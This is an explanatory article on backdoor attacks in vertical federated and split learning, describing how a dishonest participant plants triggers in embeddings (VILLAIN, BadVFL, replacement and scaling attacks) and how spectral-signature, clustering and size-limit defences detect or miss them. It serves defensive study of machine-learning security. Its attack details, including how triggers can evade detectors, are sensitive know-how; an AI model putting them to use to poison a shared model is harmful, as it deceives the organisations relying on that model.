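# Detecting backdoors from anomalous embeddings in federated and split learning, and how detection holds up on harder datasets

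## How can one participant plant a backdoor in a jointly trained model?

In federated learning, several organisations train one machine-learning model together. Each keeps its own data and shares only the results of computations on it, such as model weights or the intermediate values of a neural network. Privacy law makes this attractive to banks, hospitals and insurers. But because the data stays private, no party can check what the others feed into the model, so a dishonest party can plant a backdoor. The finished model then works normally unless a particular pattern appears in its input, in which case it gives the answer the dishonest party chose.

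In horizontal federated learning, the participants hold different examples with the same features. For instance, two hospitals might record the same measurements about different patients. Each trains a full copy of the model on its own patients' data and sends the changed weights to a central server, which merges them. *VILLAIN* (Bai, Chen and colleagues, 2023) cites Google's Gboard keyboard as a working example.

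In vertical federated learning, the participants hold different features of the same examples. A bank and an insurance company may have the same customers, for instance, but the bank knows their account balances, the insurer knows their claims, and neither has the other's data. Neither can train the whole model alone because neither has the whole input, so they divide one neural network into parts and each runs its own, which is called split learning. The two names overlap in the literature, and the network is much the same under either. *SecureSplit* (Dou, Cui and colleagues, 2026) lists vertical federated learning and split learning as different things, while Bai and colleagues treat "vertical split learning" as one form of vertical federated learning.

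### One step of vertical training

Suppose the bank wants to predict which borrowers will repay. It knows from past loans who did, so it holds the labels and acts as the server. It also has features, so it is a participant alongside the insurer. (In many experiments the server has only the labels, and between two and sixteen participants supply all the features.) The companies first match their customer lists, usually with a cryptographic protocol that finds the customers they share without exposing the rest. Then they repeat the following step many thousands of times.

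1. The server picks a batch of customer numbers and sends it to every participant.
2. Each participant *i* feeds its own features xᵢ for each customer through its bottom model Bᵢ. The output is an embedding, hᵢ = Bᵢ(xᵢ), a vector of perhaps a hundred or five hundred numbers. The participant sends the embedding to the server.
3. The server joins the embeddings end to end into one long vector, h = [h₁, …, h_N], and its top model T turns that vector into a prediction, T(h).
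4. The server compares the prediction with the true label y. The loss L(T(h), y) is a number that grows with the error, and the server adjusts the top model's weights a little in the direction that lowers it.
5. The server sends each participant the gradient ∂L/∂hᵢ, which tells how the loss would change if each number in that participant's embedding changed. The participant carries this gradient back through its bottom model by the chain rule and adjusts its own weights.

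The third stage usually joins the embeddings end to end, though some systems average them or take the largest value in each position.

The server sees every embedding and label but no one else's raw data. The insurer sees its own raw data and gradients, but no labels and no one else's embeddings. In *Understanding Backdoor Vulnerabilities in Vertical Federated Learning*, Zhao, Lu and colleagues (2026) treat this difference in knowledge as the central fact about security in such systems, because it limits the attacker and the defender in different ways.

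To make a prediction, the parties run only the first three stages. When a loan application comes in, the bank asks the insurer for an embedding of that customer, and the top model makes its prediction. Every participant therefore has to take part in every prediction. Zhao and colleagues point out that the server cannot simply drop a participant it suspects, because the top model needs that participant's embeddings as input, and leaving them out usually means rebuilding the system from scratch.

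### What a backdoor is, and how researchers measure one

A backdoor's trigger is the pattern that activates it, and the target class is the class the attacker wants the model to assign to examples with the trigger. In the loan example, this is "will repay". A dishonest insurer wants the bank's model to approve a loan for any customer whose data it adds the trigger to. It also wants the model to stay accurate for everyone else so that the bank doesn't notice anything wrong.

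Clean accuracy measures the second half of that aim. It is normally the share of examples without a trigger that the model classifies correctly. Zhao and colleagues use a stricter version that averages the accuracies of the individual classes, so a model cannot score well by getting only the most common class right.

The poison rate is the share of training examples or embeddings that carry the trigger. A rate of 1% is common. CIFAR-10 has 50,000 small colour photographs for training, split into ten classes, so 1% is 500 images, or a tenth of one class. *VFLIP* (Cho, Han and colleagues, 2024), which introduced one of the first defences made for vertical learning, uses "poisoning budgets" of 10% and 50%. These are presumably shares of the target class, since one class in ten could not supply half the training set.

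The attack success rate is the share of triggered examples that the model assigns to the target class. Even if the trigger has no effect, this rate is above zero because the model mistakes some examples from other classes for the target class. A ten-class model with a clean accuracy of 76%, about what these systems reach on CIFAR-10, gets 24% of examples wrong. If those errors fall evenly on the nine wrong classes, about 2.7% of the examples from other classes are assigned to the target class. With a clean accuracy of 63%, typical for the harder CINIC-10 dataset, the figure is about 4%. Errors are never quite even, so this baseline is higher for a target class that the model often confuses with others.

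The success rate of an attack that has no effect also depends on how success is defined. Cho and colleagues count only misclassifications, which excludes examples that already belong to the target class. Zhao and colleagues include those examples. Under their definition, a ten-class model that ignores the trigger scores 10% when averaged over all ten possible targets, because every prediction falls into exactly one class. When they ran the VILLAIN attack on CIFAR-10, it scored 9.99%, about what a model that ignores the trigger would score. Bai and colleagues, who designed the attack, had reported 98.68% on the same dataset. Zhao and colleagues attribute such gaps to training every attack under one common set-up instead of the different set-ups used in the original papers. They also found that several of the attacks were even weaker on data that organisations really do hold separately.

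Failed attacks also show roughly what success rate to expect without a working backdoor. Bai and colleagues included a comparison method that guessed only 12 to 19% of labels correctly on four ten-class image sets, and the resulting backdoors had success rates of about 5 to 18%. A defence that lowers the success rate to 5% on such data may therefore have removed the backdoor entirely, and a further drop to 3% is little evidence of a better defence. For this reason, *FILTER* (Hu, Chen and Wang, 2026) compares the success rates under its defence with random guessing rather than with zero.

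The false positive rate is the share of clean embeddings that a detector wrongly flags. Recovered accuracy is the share of triggered examples that the defended model classifies correctly. It can stay low even as the attack success rate falls, because a model with many classes can still misclassify triggered examples into classes other than the target. Zhao and colleagues call recovered accuracy "utility recovery" and count a repair as a failure if it does not restore the correct answer.

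### Why the attacker needs examples of the target class

Planting a backdoor is easy in horizontal learning because the attacker holds its own labels. It can put a trigger on a photograph of a dog, relabel the photograph "aeroplane", train on it and send the resulting weights to the server. The insurer in the vertical example can alter what it sends about a customer, but it can't change the customer's label because the bank controls the labels.

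*Practical and General Backdoor Attacks against Vertical Federated Learning* (Xuan, Chen et al., 2023) defines the attacker's objective as the sum of two losses: the ordinary loss on clean examples, and the loss on triggered examples computed as if their label were the target class *t*. Only the server computes losses, and it uses the true label *y*. If the insurer puts its trigger on a customer who repaid, then *y* = *t*, and the bank unknowingly lowers the attacker's second loss through ordinary training. If the customer defaulted, training works against the attack, because the top model learns to associate the trigger with default. A trigger spread evenly over all customers would carry no information about repayment, so the top model would learn to ignore it.

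So the attacker has to place its trigger on examples that already belong to the target class, which it must know or guess. Researchers call this a clean-label attack, since every label stays correct. The published attacks mostly start from a little outside knowledge and infer the rest during training. Bai and colleagues and Xuan and colleagues start from a single example known to be in the target class. Cho and colleagues also test a stronger attacker who has all the labels. Zhao and colleagues think even one known example is too much to assume, because a real participant may not know what the model is for or how many classes it has. Wrong guesses weaken the attack, because each one trains the top model slightly to associate the trigger with another class. In one attack that Zhao and colleagues examined, lowering the quality of the labels by 20% could cut the success rate by more than 25%.

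Clean labels cause the attacker a second problem. If a customer repaid, the genuine features in both the bank's and the insurer's columns usually predict repayment already, so the top model can learn the label with little reliance on the trigger. Several attacks therefore destroy the genuine content of the attacker's share before adding the trigger, and that destruction is one of the signs a detector can use.

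Training makes the top model sensitive to the trigger, but the backdoor causes a wrong prediction only when someone supplies that trigger while the model is in use. With an ordinary image classifier, that might mean sticking a patch on a road sign and hoping the camera catches it. In a jointly trained model, the attacker is a participant and can send the trigger directly. When the bank asks about a customer whom the insurer wants approved, the insurer sends a triggered embedding, and it sends honest embeddings for all other customers. The server therefore has a chance to detect the attack both during training and at each prediction.

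In U-shaped split learning, the participant runs the first and last layers and the server runs only the middle ones, so the participant can keep the labels. An attacker with its own labels does not need the server's. Dou and colleagues also test their defence in this setting, but most work on embeddings assumes that the server has the labels.

### Three ways to place the trigger

**Adding a vector to the embedding.** In VILLAIN, the attack of Bai and colleagues, the participant computes an honest embedding h and sends h + v, where v is a fixed vector apart from small random changes during training. It does this for some target-class examples in training and for any examples it chooses at prediction time. Because h is still part of the sum, two triggered embeddings differ from each other about as much as two clean ones do. Bai and colleagues base the size of v on the usual spread of the embedding's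 entries to make it harder to detect, but Zhao and colleagues found that the sum can still fall outside the range of clean embeddings. With two participants and a poison rate of 1%, Bai and colleagues measured success rates above 92% on all six of their datasets, two of them financial tables, with little loss of clean accuracy.

**Replacing the embedding.** In *Backdoor Attack Against Split Neural Network-Based Vertical Federated Learning*, He, Shen and colleagues (2023) have the participant send a trigger vector in place of the honest embedding. During training, the participant does this for a very small number of target-class examples. Afterwards, the same vector is meant to make the model predict the target class regardless of the server's own features. They report success rates of up to 94% over four datasets. The server receives nearly the same vector for customers who have nothing in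 common except their label. He and colleagues limit the vector's size to the largest values found among clean embeddings, but Zhao and colleagues point out that a vector as large as the largest clean one is already conspicuous. Later papers call this attack the "He attack" or BackSplitVFL. The "Fu attack" in the experiments of Dou and colleagues also replaces the embedding with a fixed vector, which it combines with an older method of guessing labels.

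**Altering the local input.** The participant can also change the data that go into its bottom model instead of changing the embedding directly. Two different attacks of this type are both called BadVFL, so published defence results are easy to misread.

BadVFL, by Xuan and colleagues, uses a fixed, visible mark. For CIFAR-10, they split each image down the middle between two participants, and the attacker put a white square of four by four pixels on its half. For film reviews, the mark was an inserted word. Before marking a target-class example, the attacker replaces its share of that example with its share of another chosen at random. The server may then receive an embedding of half a dog with a white square, alongside the honest participant's embedding of half an aeroplane, under the label "aeroplane". On CIFAR-10, the attack succeeded 94.98% of the time and lowered clean accuracy by 0.27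 percentage points.

*BadVFL* (Naseri, Han and De Cristofaro, 2023) describes an attack that uses a source class as well as a target class. The attacker adds a small perturbation to its share of some source-class examples and tunes its bottom model so that their embeddings move close to those of the target class. These examples keep their correct source-class labels, so the attack departs from the rule that only target-class examples are worth poisoning. It relies on the top model being unable to tell the two groups of embeddings apart. (The paper is not quite consistent about which class is altered. One passage describes altering target-class examples, but in the formula that the attack minimises, the altered examples come from the source class.) With two participants on CIFAR-10 and randomly chosen classes, the attack had a success rate of 85% and reduced clean accuracy by 4%. It was weaker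 and more visible than the attack by Xuan and colleagues, though the two groups used different set-ups.

Two different attacks are called "BadVFL". Cho and colleagues use the name for the fixed-mark attack by Xuan and colleagues, while Dou and colleagues use it for the attack by Naseri and colleagues. Zhao and colleagues test both and put an asterisk on the attack by Xuan and colleagues.

In Zhao and colleagues' tests on satellite images, attacks on the embedding itself worked better than input triggers, whether the attacker supplied half of the top model's input or a sixteenth. They suggest that passing through the bottom model weakens an input trigger before it reaches the server, which would explain the difference.

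### What the server could notice

The server cannot see the insurer's data or bottom model, but it has the embeddings and, during training, the labels. Backdoors had already shown up in the activations of centrally trained networks. The attacks above also leave three traces that a server might look for in the embeddings.

**Unusual size.** A simplified top model makes clear why size matters. Let it be a single linear layer, so that the score of class *c* is the sum of w_{c,i} · hᵢ over all participants *i*, where w_{c,i} are the weights that class *c* gives to participant *i*'s embedding. An attacker *a* who wants an example of true class *c* to come out as the target *t* needs

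(w_{t,a} − w_{c,a}) · hₐ > Σ_{i≠a} (w_{c,i} − w_{t,i}) · hᵢ.

The right side is the other participants' combined evidence for the true class. The left side is at most the length of the weight difference times the length of hₐ. The attacker therefore needs either a top model that has learned from the poisoning to give the trigger a lot of weight, or a long embedding, and an attack may use both. With more honest participants, the attacker has more evidence to outweigh. In Bai and colleagues' tests on CIFAR-10, VILLAIN's success rate fell from 98.68% with two participants to 23.57% with sixteen, although the attacker's label guesses also became less accurate.

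Zhao and colleagues measure an embedding's size by its largest absolute entry, which is simpler than the usual norm, the square root of the sum of the squared entries. They compare this size with those of the same participant's training embeddings and compute a score of min(1, 2(1 − F)), where F is the share of training embeddings that are no larger. An embedding of median size or below scores 1, and one larger than 99% of the training embeddings scores 0.02. They evaluated the score by the area under the ROC curve, which is the chance that a random triggered embedding is ranked as more suspicious than a random clean one, with 0.5 equivalent to guessing. The area was close to 1 for attacks with a high success rate. It was only 0.6 to 0.7 for attacks that succeeded less than 20% of the time, but there is little need to detect those.

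**Unusual similarity within a class.** The embeddings of customers who repaid normally differ from one another because the customers differ. If the insurer replaces some of them with a trigger vector, the replaced embeddings are nearly identical. Hu and colleagues look for this by measuring the distance between embeddings from the same participant with the same label. They argue that adding random noise to the trigger does not hide it, because enough noise to restore normal distances would usually spoil the backdoor.

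The same test can barely detect VILLAIN, because adding the same vector v to two embeddings doesn't change the distance between them: (h₁ + v) − (h₂ + v) = h₁ − h₂. When Hu and colleagues plotted a batch of CIFAR-10 embeddings under this attack, the poisoned ones lay close to the benign ones of the same class. The test also needs labels, which the server has during training but not for a new loan application.

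**Mismatch with the other participants.** The bank's features and the insurer's describe the same person, so their embeddings are related in regular ways. Cho and colleagues base their defence on a change in that relationship. In training, the trigger appears beside other participants' embeddings of target-class examples, because those are the only examples worth poisoning. At prediction time the attacker adds it to examples of other classes, so the server receives a combination that did not occur in training, such as the insurer's trigger beside a bank embedding typical of people who default. Neither embedding has to be unusual on its own. A small trigger or one hidden in the input can cause the same mismatch if it changes the embedding enough to change the prediction.

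The attack of Naseri and colleagues fits this account less well. During training, it already pairs target-like embeddings from the attacker with the others' source-class embeddings, so a detector that learned from the training data might classify such pairs as normal. Even when a detector finds that two participants' embeddings do not fit together, it may not be able to tell which of them sent the false one. Cho and colleagues decide by majority vote, assuming that attackers make up less than half of the participants. This assumption fails if only two participants, such as a bank and an insurer, supply features, because a single attacker is then half of them.

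## Why would a backdoor show up in a network's activations?

Researchers first found backdoors in activations under central training, where one party trains the whole network on data gathered from others. The attacker supplies some of the examples and chooses their labels, but has no part in the training. In a typical attack, the attacker changes one pixel in each of 250 aeroplane photographs, labels them "bird" and adds them to the CIFAR-10 training set, which has 5,000 real bird images.

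The network now has to give one label to two kinds of picture. Everything about the aeroplanes except the altered pixel points to another class, so only the pixel explains their label. Training strengthens whatever helps to predict the label, and the pixel's signal grows as it passes through the layers. A negligible change to the photograph can therefore move the activations in the last layers a long way, and in much the same direction each time. In those activations, the class "bird" then consists of a large group of birds and a small group of aeroplanes some distance away.

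Two papers from 2018 used this to detect backdoors. In *Spectral Signatures in Backdoor Attacks*, Tran, Li and Mądry looked for the second group in the directions along which a class's activations vary. In *Detecting Backdoor Attacks on Deep Neural Networks by Activation Clustering*, Chen, Carvalho and colleagues looked for it with a clustering algorithm. Both papers found that training creates most of the separation. When Chen and colleagues clustered the raw pixels of MNIST's handwritten digits, with a tenth of the data poisoned, they got an F1 score of 16%. (F1 combines the share of poisoned examples found with the share of alarms that are correct.) Clustering the activations of the last hidden layer gave nearly 100%. Tran and colleagues also failed to find the poison in raw images. The length of the activation vectors wasn't enough either, because the lengths of clean and poisoned examples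 overlapped substantially.

### Spectral signatures

The method of Tran and colleagues starts from a network already trained on the suspect data. For each class, the defender does the following.

1. Run the class's n training examples through the network and record the activations of a late layer, one vector rᵢ per example.
2. Compute the class mean r̄ and subtract it from every vector.
3. Stack the centred vectors as the rows of a matrix and find its top right singular vector v. This is the unit vector along which the class's activations vary most.
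4. Give each example the score τᵢ = ((rᵢ − r̄) · v)², its squared distance from the mean along that direction.
5. Remove the examples with the highest scores, one and a half times as many as the attacker could have poisoned, and retrain the network from scratch on the rest.

The defender does not know the target class, so it has to remove examples from every class. If it assumes at most 250 poisoned images, it throws out 375 from each of CIFAR-10's ten classes, or 3,750 in total. This did little harm on CIFAR-10, where accuracy stayed between 92 and 93%.

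The method works only if v points from the clean group towards the poisoned one. Let ε be the poisoned share of the class, Δ the difference between the two groups' means, and Σ_clean and Σ_poisoned the covariance matrices within each group. The covariance of the whole class is then

Σ = (1 − ε)Σ_clean + εΣ_poisoned + ε(1 − ε)ΔΔᵀ.

The first two terms are the ordinary variation among birds and among aeroplanes, and the last is the gap between the groups. If the last term is large enough, the direction of greatest variation lies close to Δ. Tran and colleagues prove that a sufficient condition is

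‖Δ‖² ≥ 6σ²/ε, with ε < ½,

where σ² is an upper limit on the variance of either group in any direction. Some threshold along v then leaves less than a share ε of each group on the wrong side. So the gap between the means has to be large relative to the spread within the groups, and it has to be larger still when few examples are poisoned.

For example, suppose a class has 100 examples with two activations each, and the trigger moves an example 10 units to the right, while natural differences move it up or down. The 90 clean examples have a horizontal position of 0, and the 10 poisoned ones have a horizontal position of 10. Half of each group has a vertical position of 1 and the other half has −1. The class mean is at (1, 0). The horizontal variance is 0.1 × 0.9 × 10² = 9 and the vertical variance is 1, so v, the direction of greatest variance, is horizontal. Every clean example scores (0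 − 1)² = 1 and every poisoned one scores (10 − 1)² = 81. Removing the 15 highest-scoring examples therefore removes all 10 poisoned examples and 5 clean ones.

If the natural differences grow from 1 unit to 4 while the trigger still moves examples by 10 units, the vertical variance becomes 16. That is more than the horizontal variance of 9, so v is vertical. Every example, clean or poisoned, now scores 4² = 16. Using the spectral score to remove fifteen examples therefore works no better than removing fifteen at random, which would catch one or two of the ten poisoned ones. A plot of the points would still show two groups, but the method misses them because it scores examples only along the direction of greatest variation.

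The score fails when the poisoned share is too small or too close to one half. With the original spread of 1 unit and one example in a hundred poisoned, the trigger contributes a variance of 0.99, slightly less than the natural variation, so the score fails again. With half of the class poisoned, v is horizontal, but the class mean lies midway between the groups, so every example scores 25. In general, the clean group lies ε‖Δ‖ from the class mean and the poisoned group lies (1 − ε)‖Δ‖ from it, so the difference between these distances disappears as ε approaches one half.

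On CIFAR-10 the gap was usually large enough. Tran and colleagues used pixels, crosses and L-shapes as triggers, and added poisoned images equal to 5% or 10% of the target class. In their main results, the attacks succeeded on 74 to 99.9% of triggered images. After removal and retraining, the success rate was within one percentage point of the rate for a network trained on clean data. The removal step often left no poisoned images. In the worst case, in the class "bird", it left 57 of 250. With 500 poisoned images the same attack left 7, as one would expect if a larger ε makes the group easier to find.

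Tran and colleagues also merged cats and dogs into one class, "pets", to increase the natural spread. Spectral signatures still removed every poisoned car image. But merging two classes widens the spread less than one might think, because the network is no longer trained to tell cats and dogs apart.

### Activation clustering

Chen and colleagues look for the second group directly. They record the activations of the last hidden layer, separate them by class, and use independent component analysis to reduce each vector to ten numbers, because distances don't distinguish well between points with thousands of coordinates. They then split each class into two clusters with k-means. The algorithm places two centres, assigns each example to the nearer one, moves each centre to the mean of its examples, and repeats both steps until nothing changes.

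K-means splits the points into two clusters because it is set to, whether or not the data contains two groups. Two centres almost always fit a set of points better than one, and no step of the algorithm tests whether the better fit reflects real groups. For example, when points are spread evenly along a line from 0 to 1, k-means cuts the line in the middle, and the average squared distance to the nearest centre falls by three quarters, even though there are no groups. K-means also splits a clean class of birds in two, perhaps into light birds and dark ones. The defender therefore needs a second test to decide whether the clusters indicate poison, and Chen and colleagues tried three.

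The simplest check compares the sizes of the two clusters. In the paper's tests, clean classes split fairly evenly, with 30 to 47% of examples in the smaller cluster. In poisoned classes, the smaller cluster held 9 to 29%, close to the true poisoned share. This check works only if the attacker poisons well under half of the class.

Another test uses the silhouette score. If a is an example's average distance to the others in its own cluster and b is its average distance to those in the other cluster, its silhouette is (b − a)/max(a, b). The score is near 1 for tight, distant clusters and near 0 when the boundary is arbitrary. Clean classes averaged 0.07 to 0.11 and poisoned ones 0.09 to 0.33. Chen and colleagues suggested a threshold between 0.10 and 0.15, but the ranges already overlap on these easy datasets. A set of traffic warning signs scored 0.09 both with and without poison.

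Their preferred test is slower because it requires another training run for each suspicious cluster. The defender trains a new network without the cluster, then uses it to classify the removed examples. The new network should classify genuine birds mostly as birds and triggered aeroplanes as aeroplanes. This test identified the poisoned clusters in all their experiments.

Chen and colleagues also tried a mixed class of sevens, eights and nines, and still separated the poisoned examples from the rest with over 99% accuracy. They argue that poisoned examples still resemble their original class, which the network has to distinguish from the target class. It has no such reason to separate a seven from a nine once both have the same label. This argument depends on the poisoned examples being mislabelled.

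Later work found that the overlap in silhouette scores is a serious problem. *Backdoor Vulnerabilities in Normally Trained Deep Learning Models* (2022) applied the test to triggers that work on networks nobody has poisoned. Sets with and without triggered images had much the same scores, and many of the highest scores belonged to clean sets. This case is hard for the method because there was no planted trigger for training to amplify. But *An Overview of Backdoor Attacks Against Deep Neural Networks and Possible Defences* (2021) notes that some planted triggers, such as a single altered pixel on CIFAR-10, also leave clean and poisoned examples poorly separated.

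### Tests on larger photographs

Wang, Li and colleagues (2022), in *PiDAn*, compared both methods with their own on ILSVRC2012, the photographs from the 2012 ImageNet competition. They used 20 of its 1,000 classes, with 800 genuine images in each, and added 400 poisoned images to the target class. Besides the ordinary attack, they tested one that also adds correctly labelled images containing the trigger, and one whose poisoned images look to a person like the target class.

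Spectral signatures did badly. Over ten pairs of source and target classes, the method removed between 0 and 174 of the 400 poisoned images, and the retrained networks still misclassified 55 to 97% of triggered images. The comparison was not quite fair, however, because Wang and colleagues removed only 15% of the class, or 180 of its 1,200 images. Even a perfect ranking would have left 220 poisoned images, more than half, in the training data. Under the rule in the original paper, a defender who expected 400 poisoned images would have removed 600 images.

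The spectral score still ranked the images poorly. It caught 101 poisoned images on average, whereas drawing 180 images at random would have caught about 60. It did worse than a random draw for two of the ten pairs, and for one of those it caught none. Poor ranking is expected when natural variation dominates the top direction, as in the example with the 4-unit spread.

Activation clustering had a different problem, which was that a defender could not use its silhouette score to identify the poisoned classes. With a threshold of 0.10, it detected about half of the poisoned classes but also flagged 38 to 40% of the clean ones. At 0.15 it flagged almost no classes of either kind, because both scored between about 0.08 and 0.14. The clusters were still informative. When Wang and colleagues specified which class was poisoned, the method found 75 to 80% of the poisoned images and wrongly removed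 7 to 12% of the clean ones.

PiDAn, their own method, is almost the reverse of spectral signatures. It assumes that the main directions of variation within a class belong to the clean examples, and removes them first. In the two-group example with the wide spread, this would remove the vertical direction and leave the horizontal one, where the trigger is obvious. PiDAn then gives each example a weight, chosen to make the weighted sum of what remains as long as possible. If two bell curves fit the weights much better than one, it flags the class and splits the weights with k-means. On the ImageNet photographs, it detected 88 to 100% of poisoned classes at its strictest threshold and flagged about 2% of clean ones. Within poisoned classes, it found over 95% of the poisoned images.

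The method needs some examples known to be clean, which it uses to centre the activations. With a clean sample equal to 0.2% of the training images, it detected only about 64% of poisoned classes under two of the attacks. It also tended to miss classes with only 5% of their images poisoned, although those attacks were weaker. The ImageNet subset was much smaller than the full dataset, with twenty classes of 800 images, and a third of the target class was poisoned. Still, the study shows that near-perfect results on CIFAR-10 and MNIST did not carry over to larger photographs.

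### Fusing the two scores

The two methods might still make up for each other's mistakes. *Fusing Spectral Signatures and Activation Clustering for Backdoor Detection* (Tamang, 2026) tested this on CIFAR-10 and on PneumoniaMNIST, a set of small chest X-rays labelled normal or pneumonia. The images are only 28 or 32 pixels wide, so these experiments provide little evidence about ImageNet-sized photographs. The trigger was a white square of three by three pixels, which made the network classify X-rays showing pneumonia as normal.

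Spectral scores are not comparable between classes, so Tamang replaces each score with its rank within the class, scaled from 0 to 1. The k-means clustering step gives a flag of 1 to examples in the smaller cluster, but only if that cluster holds at most 35% of the class. Without this limit, k-means would flag examples in every clean class. The fused score is the average of the rank and the flag.

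Tamang reports the area under the ROC curve (0.5 is chance) for the spectral and fused scores, and the share of poisoned images that clustering flagged. The table also lists the poisoned share of the target class and the highest area under the curve that a ranking within classes could reach, both calculated from Tamang's figures.

| Dataset | Poison rate | Poisoned share of target class | Spectral area | Highest possible area | Found by clustering | Fused area |
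|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| X-rays | 1% | 4% | 0.986 | 0.986 | 99.6% | 1.000 |
| X-rays | 5% | 16% | 0.940 | 0.941 | 99.8% | 0.999 |
| X-rays | 10% | 28% | 0.894 | 0.900 | 99.5% | 0.996 |
| CIFAR-10 | 1% | 9% | 0.934 | 0.959 | 91.6% | 0.968 |
| CIFAR-10 | 5% | 33% | 0.811 | 0.851 | 96.0% | 0.963 |
| CIFAR-10 | 10% | 50% | 0.545 | 0.778 | 0% | 0.545 |

The spectral area has a ceiling because images are ranked within each class, so an innocent X-ray at the top of the clean class gets the same rank as a poisoned one at the top of the target class. On the X-rays, the measured areas almost reach this ceiling, so the spectral score separated poisoned from clean images nearly perfectly within the target class. Its apparent decline from 0.986 to 0.894 comes from the ranking. Fusion mostly adds the knowledge of which class is poisoned there, and clustering alone supplies that. Tamang does not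 claim that the fused score is better than clustering by itself.

A stricter rule, which flags an image only if both methods flag it, shows the same effect. In one run it found 145 of 235 poisoned X-rays, while clustering alone found all 235. Neither flagged any clean images. The stricter rule can flag only the top tenth of each class by spectral rank, about 145 images here, so it could not have found more.

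In the last row both methods fail, although the backdoor succeeded 97% of the time. Tamang poisoned 5,000 images and relabelled them as the target class, which already had 5,000 of its own. If k-means separated the two groups properly, each cluster held half of the class, and the 35% limit would have suppressed the flag. Tamang confirmed that no image in any class was flagged but did not check the clusters. Tamang does not explain why the spectral method failed, but an explanation follows from Tran and colleagues' algebra. When half the class is poisoned (ε = ½), both groups are equally far from the class mean, so their scores should be about the same.

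Clustering was also unreliable on clean data. In two of five training runs on unpoisoned CIFAR-10, it flagged about 3% of the images, or over a thousand false alarms, and in the other three it flagged none. The runs differed only in their random seed.

### What carries over to vertical federated learning

Both methods need activations and labels in the same place. In horizontal learning, each participant has both for its own examples, and *SCRUB-FL* (2026) computes the spectral score there. In vertical learning, the server has both during training, so it can sort one participant's embeddings by class, centre them and compute the same scores.

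The argument about separation and spread also applies to VILLAIN, which adds a nearly constant vector v to some embeddings of the target class, so Δ ≈ v in the formula. Cho and colleagues describe v as a pattern of entries γσ̄ and −γσ̄ over the M most variable positions of the embedding, where σ̄ is those positions' average standard deviation and γ sets the strength. Its squared length is γ²σ̄²M. With a tenth of the class poisoned, the condition of Tran and colleagues is met if this is at least 60σ². If the positions varied independently and about equally, σ² would be close to σ̄², and a trigger with γ = 1 over 60 positions would be large enough. If they all rose and fell together, σ² would be about Mσ̄², and γ would have to be nearly 8. Cho and colleagues tested strengths from 0.1 to 4.5. The condition is sufficient but not necessary, so the score may catch weaker triggers, but whether it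 does depends on how correlated the embedding's positions are, which depends on the data.

Other assumptions fail in vertical learning, including the assumption that the attacker can change labels. In the central attacks, the poisoned aeroplane keeps its aeroplane features under the label "bird", and this conflict helps to separate it from the real birds. An attacker in vertical learning has to poison genuine members of the target class instead. If it only adds a trigger, the rest of the embedding still matches the label, so any separation from clean examples has to come from the trigger. Attacks that first replace the attacker's share of an example with its share of another example restore some of the conflict.

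The poisoned share can also be much larger, and Cho and colleagues tested shares from 10 to 90%, presumably of the target class. At 50%, the spectral score would lose its signal for the same reason as on CIFAR-10. Above 50%, the clean embeddings would be the minority, and both methods would tend to remove them. Dou and colleagues use the usual poison rate of 1% of a ten-class dataset, which is a tenth of the target class and well within the workable range.

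**The server sees partial embeddings.** In central training, the defender inspects a late layer that has processed the whole input and separates the classes. An embedding comes from one participant's features, before the top model combines them with anything else. Half a photograph or a few columns of a bank's table may contain little information about the class, so embeddings can vary widely within a class. When the attacker adds its trigger directly to the embedding, the trigger skips the bottom model, and only the top model's weights amplify it, after the server receives the embedding.

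The server could analyse all participants' embeddings joined together, but this leaves Δ unchanged and adds the honest participants' natural variation, any of which may dominate the top direction. It could also inspect a hidden layer of its own top model, where the trigger's effect should be stronger, but an anomaly there would not identify the participant responsible because the layer mixes all of them. The server also cannot pool the participants' embeddings as if they were more examples of the same kind, because each participant's embeddings come from different features.

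**Poisoning can start at any epoch** (one pass through the training data). The central methods assume a fixed dataset, which the defender inspects once, after training. In vertical learning, participants send new embeddings every epoch, so a participant can send an honest embedding of a customer in one epoch and a triggered one in the next. In Cho and colleagues' experiments, attackers start after epoch 5 or 20, usually out of 50, and Dou and colleagues tried starting rounds from 20 to 100. Because an inspection before the attack finds nothing, the server has to repeat it throughout training, including early on, when the bottom models have learned little and the classes are still mixed.

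Deleting poisoned images and retraining repairs a network when the poison is in the images, but in vertical learning the poison comes from a participant. That participant also takes part in the retraining and can poison other examples.

**In vertical learning, the attacker controls its part of the representation.** Chen and colleagues thought their method was hard to evade because the attacker only supplies images, and would have to design ones whose activations resemble the target class without controlling how the network is trained. Wang and colleagues tested a stronger attacker, who trains the network to make clean and poisoned activations alike. PiDAn still detected the poisoned class, and the network's accuracy fell heavily as the attacker pushed harder to make the activations alike. A participant in vertical learning doesn't need to influence the whole network. As Zhao and colleagues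 point out, it can send arbitrary embeddings, free of limits such as the valid range of a pixel. It can choose the size and direction of Δ, and since it also computes its own clean embeddings, it has some influence on σ². PiDAn also needs clean reference examples, which would come from the participant under suspicion.

A trigger small enough to disappear in the natural spread of embeddings also has less effect on the top model. But the server cannot count on the wide gap between poisoned and clean embeddings that central training tends to produce, and a ready-made clustering algorithm is not enough to find a narrow one. Dou and colleagues found direct clustering ineffective even after a transformation that moved the two groups further apart, so their filter uses a different rule.

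## Can the server stop a backdoor by limiting the size of embeddings?

The server could measure the length of each embedding a participant sends before it looks for groups among them. Cho and colleagues point out that vertical federated learning doesn't limit this length. An insurer could multiply an embedding by ten before sending it, and the protocol would run as usual.

*Hijack Vertical Federated Learning Models As One Party* (Qiu, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) uses a baseline attack in which the attacker picks an example of the target class, multiplies its embedding by a factor such as 10, and sends the result in place of the embedding of the customer it wants misclassified. With two participants, the attack was effective when the attacker held more than half of the features. Its success also depended on which features the attacker held. In a dataset of Android apps, one participant had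 statistics about each app's permissions and the other had its written description. The attack succeeded 100% of the time for the participant with the statistics and 11% of the time for the one with the descriptions.

The algebra of a typical top model explains both results. Most use ReLU activations, which turn negative numbers into 0 and leave positive ones alone, so doubling the input of a layer doubles its output, apart from the layer's constant terms. If attacker *a* multiplies its embedding by a large number s, the constants and the other participants' embeddings become negligible, and the class scores are approximately

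T([s·hₐ, h_others]) ≈ s · T₀([hₐ, 0]),

where T₀ is the top model without its constants. The predicted class then depends on hₐ alone. Pang, Yuan and colleagues (2022), in *ADI*, found inputs with the same effect in typical vertical systems: one participant's input dominated the prediction and the others contributed almost nothing. But scaling only amplifies what the top model has already learned about the attacker's features. If they say little about the class, a longer embedding may just give a more confident wrong answer.

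### Rejecting, clipping and normalising

Size limits came to federated learning through the horizontal kind, where an attacker has to enlarge its change to the model's weights so that it survives the server's averaging. Sun, Kairouz and colleagues (2019), in *Can You Really Backdoor Federated Learning?*, first consider ignoring any change whose norm exceeds a threshold M. They then assume that the attacker knows M and always stays within it. Rejection gains nothing over shrinking in that case, so they analyse the server as if it replaced each change Δ with

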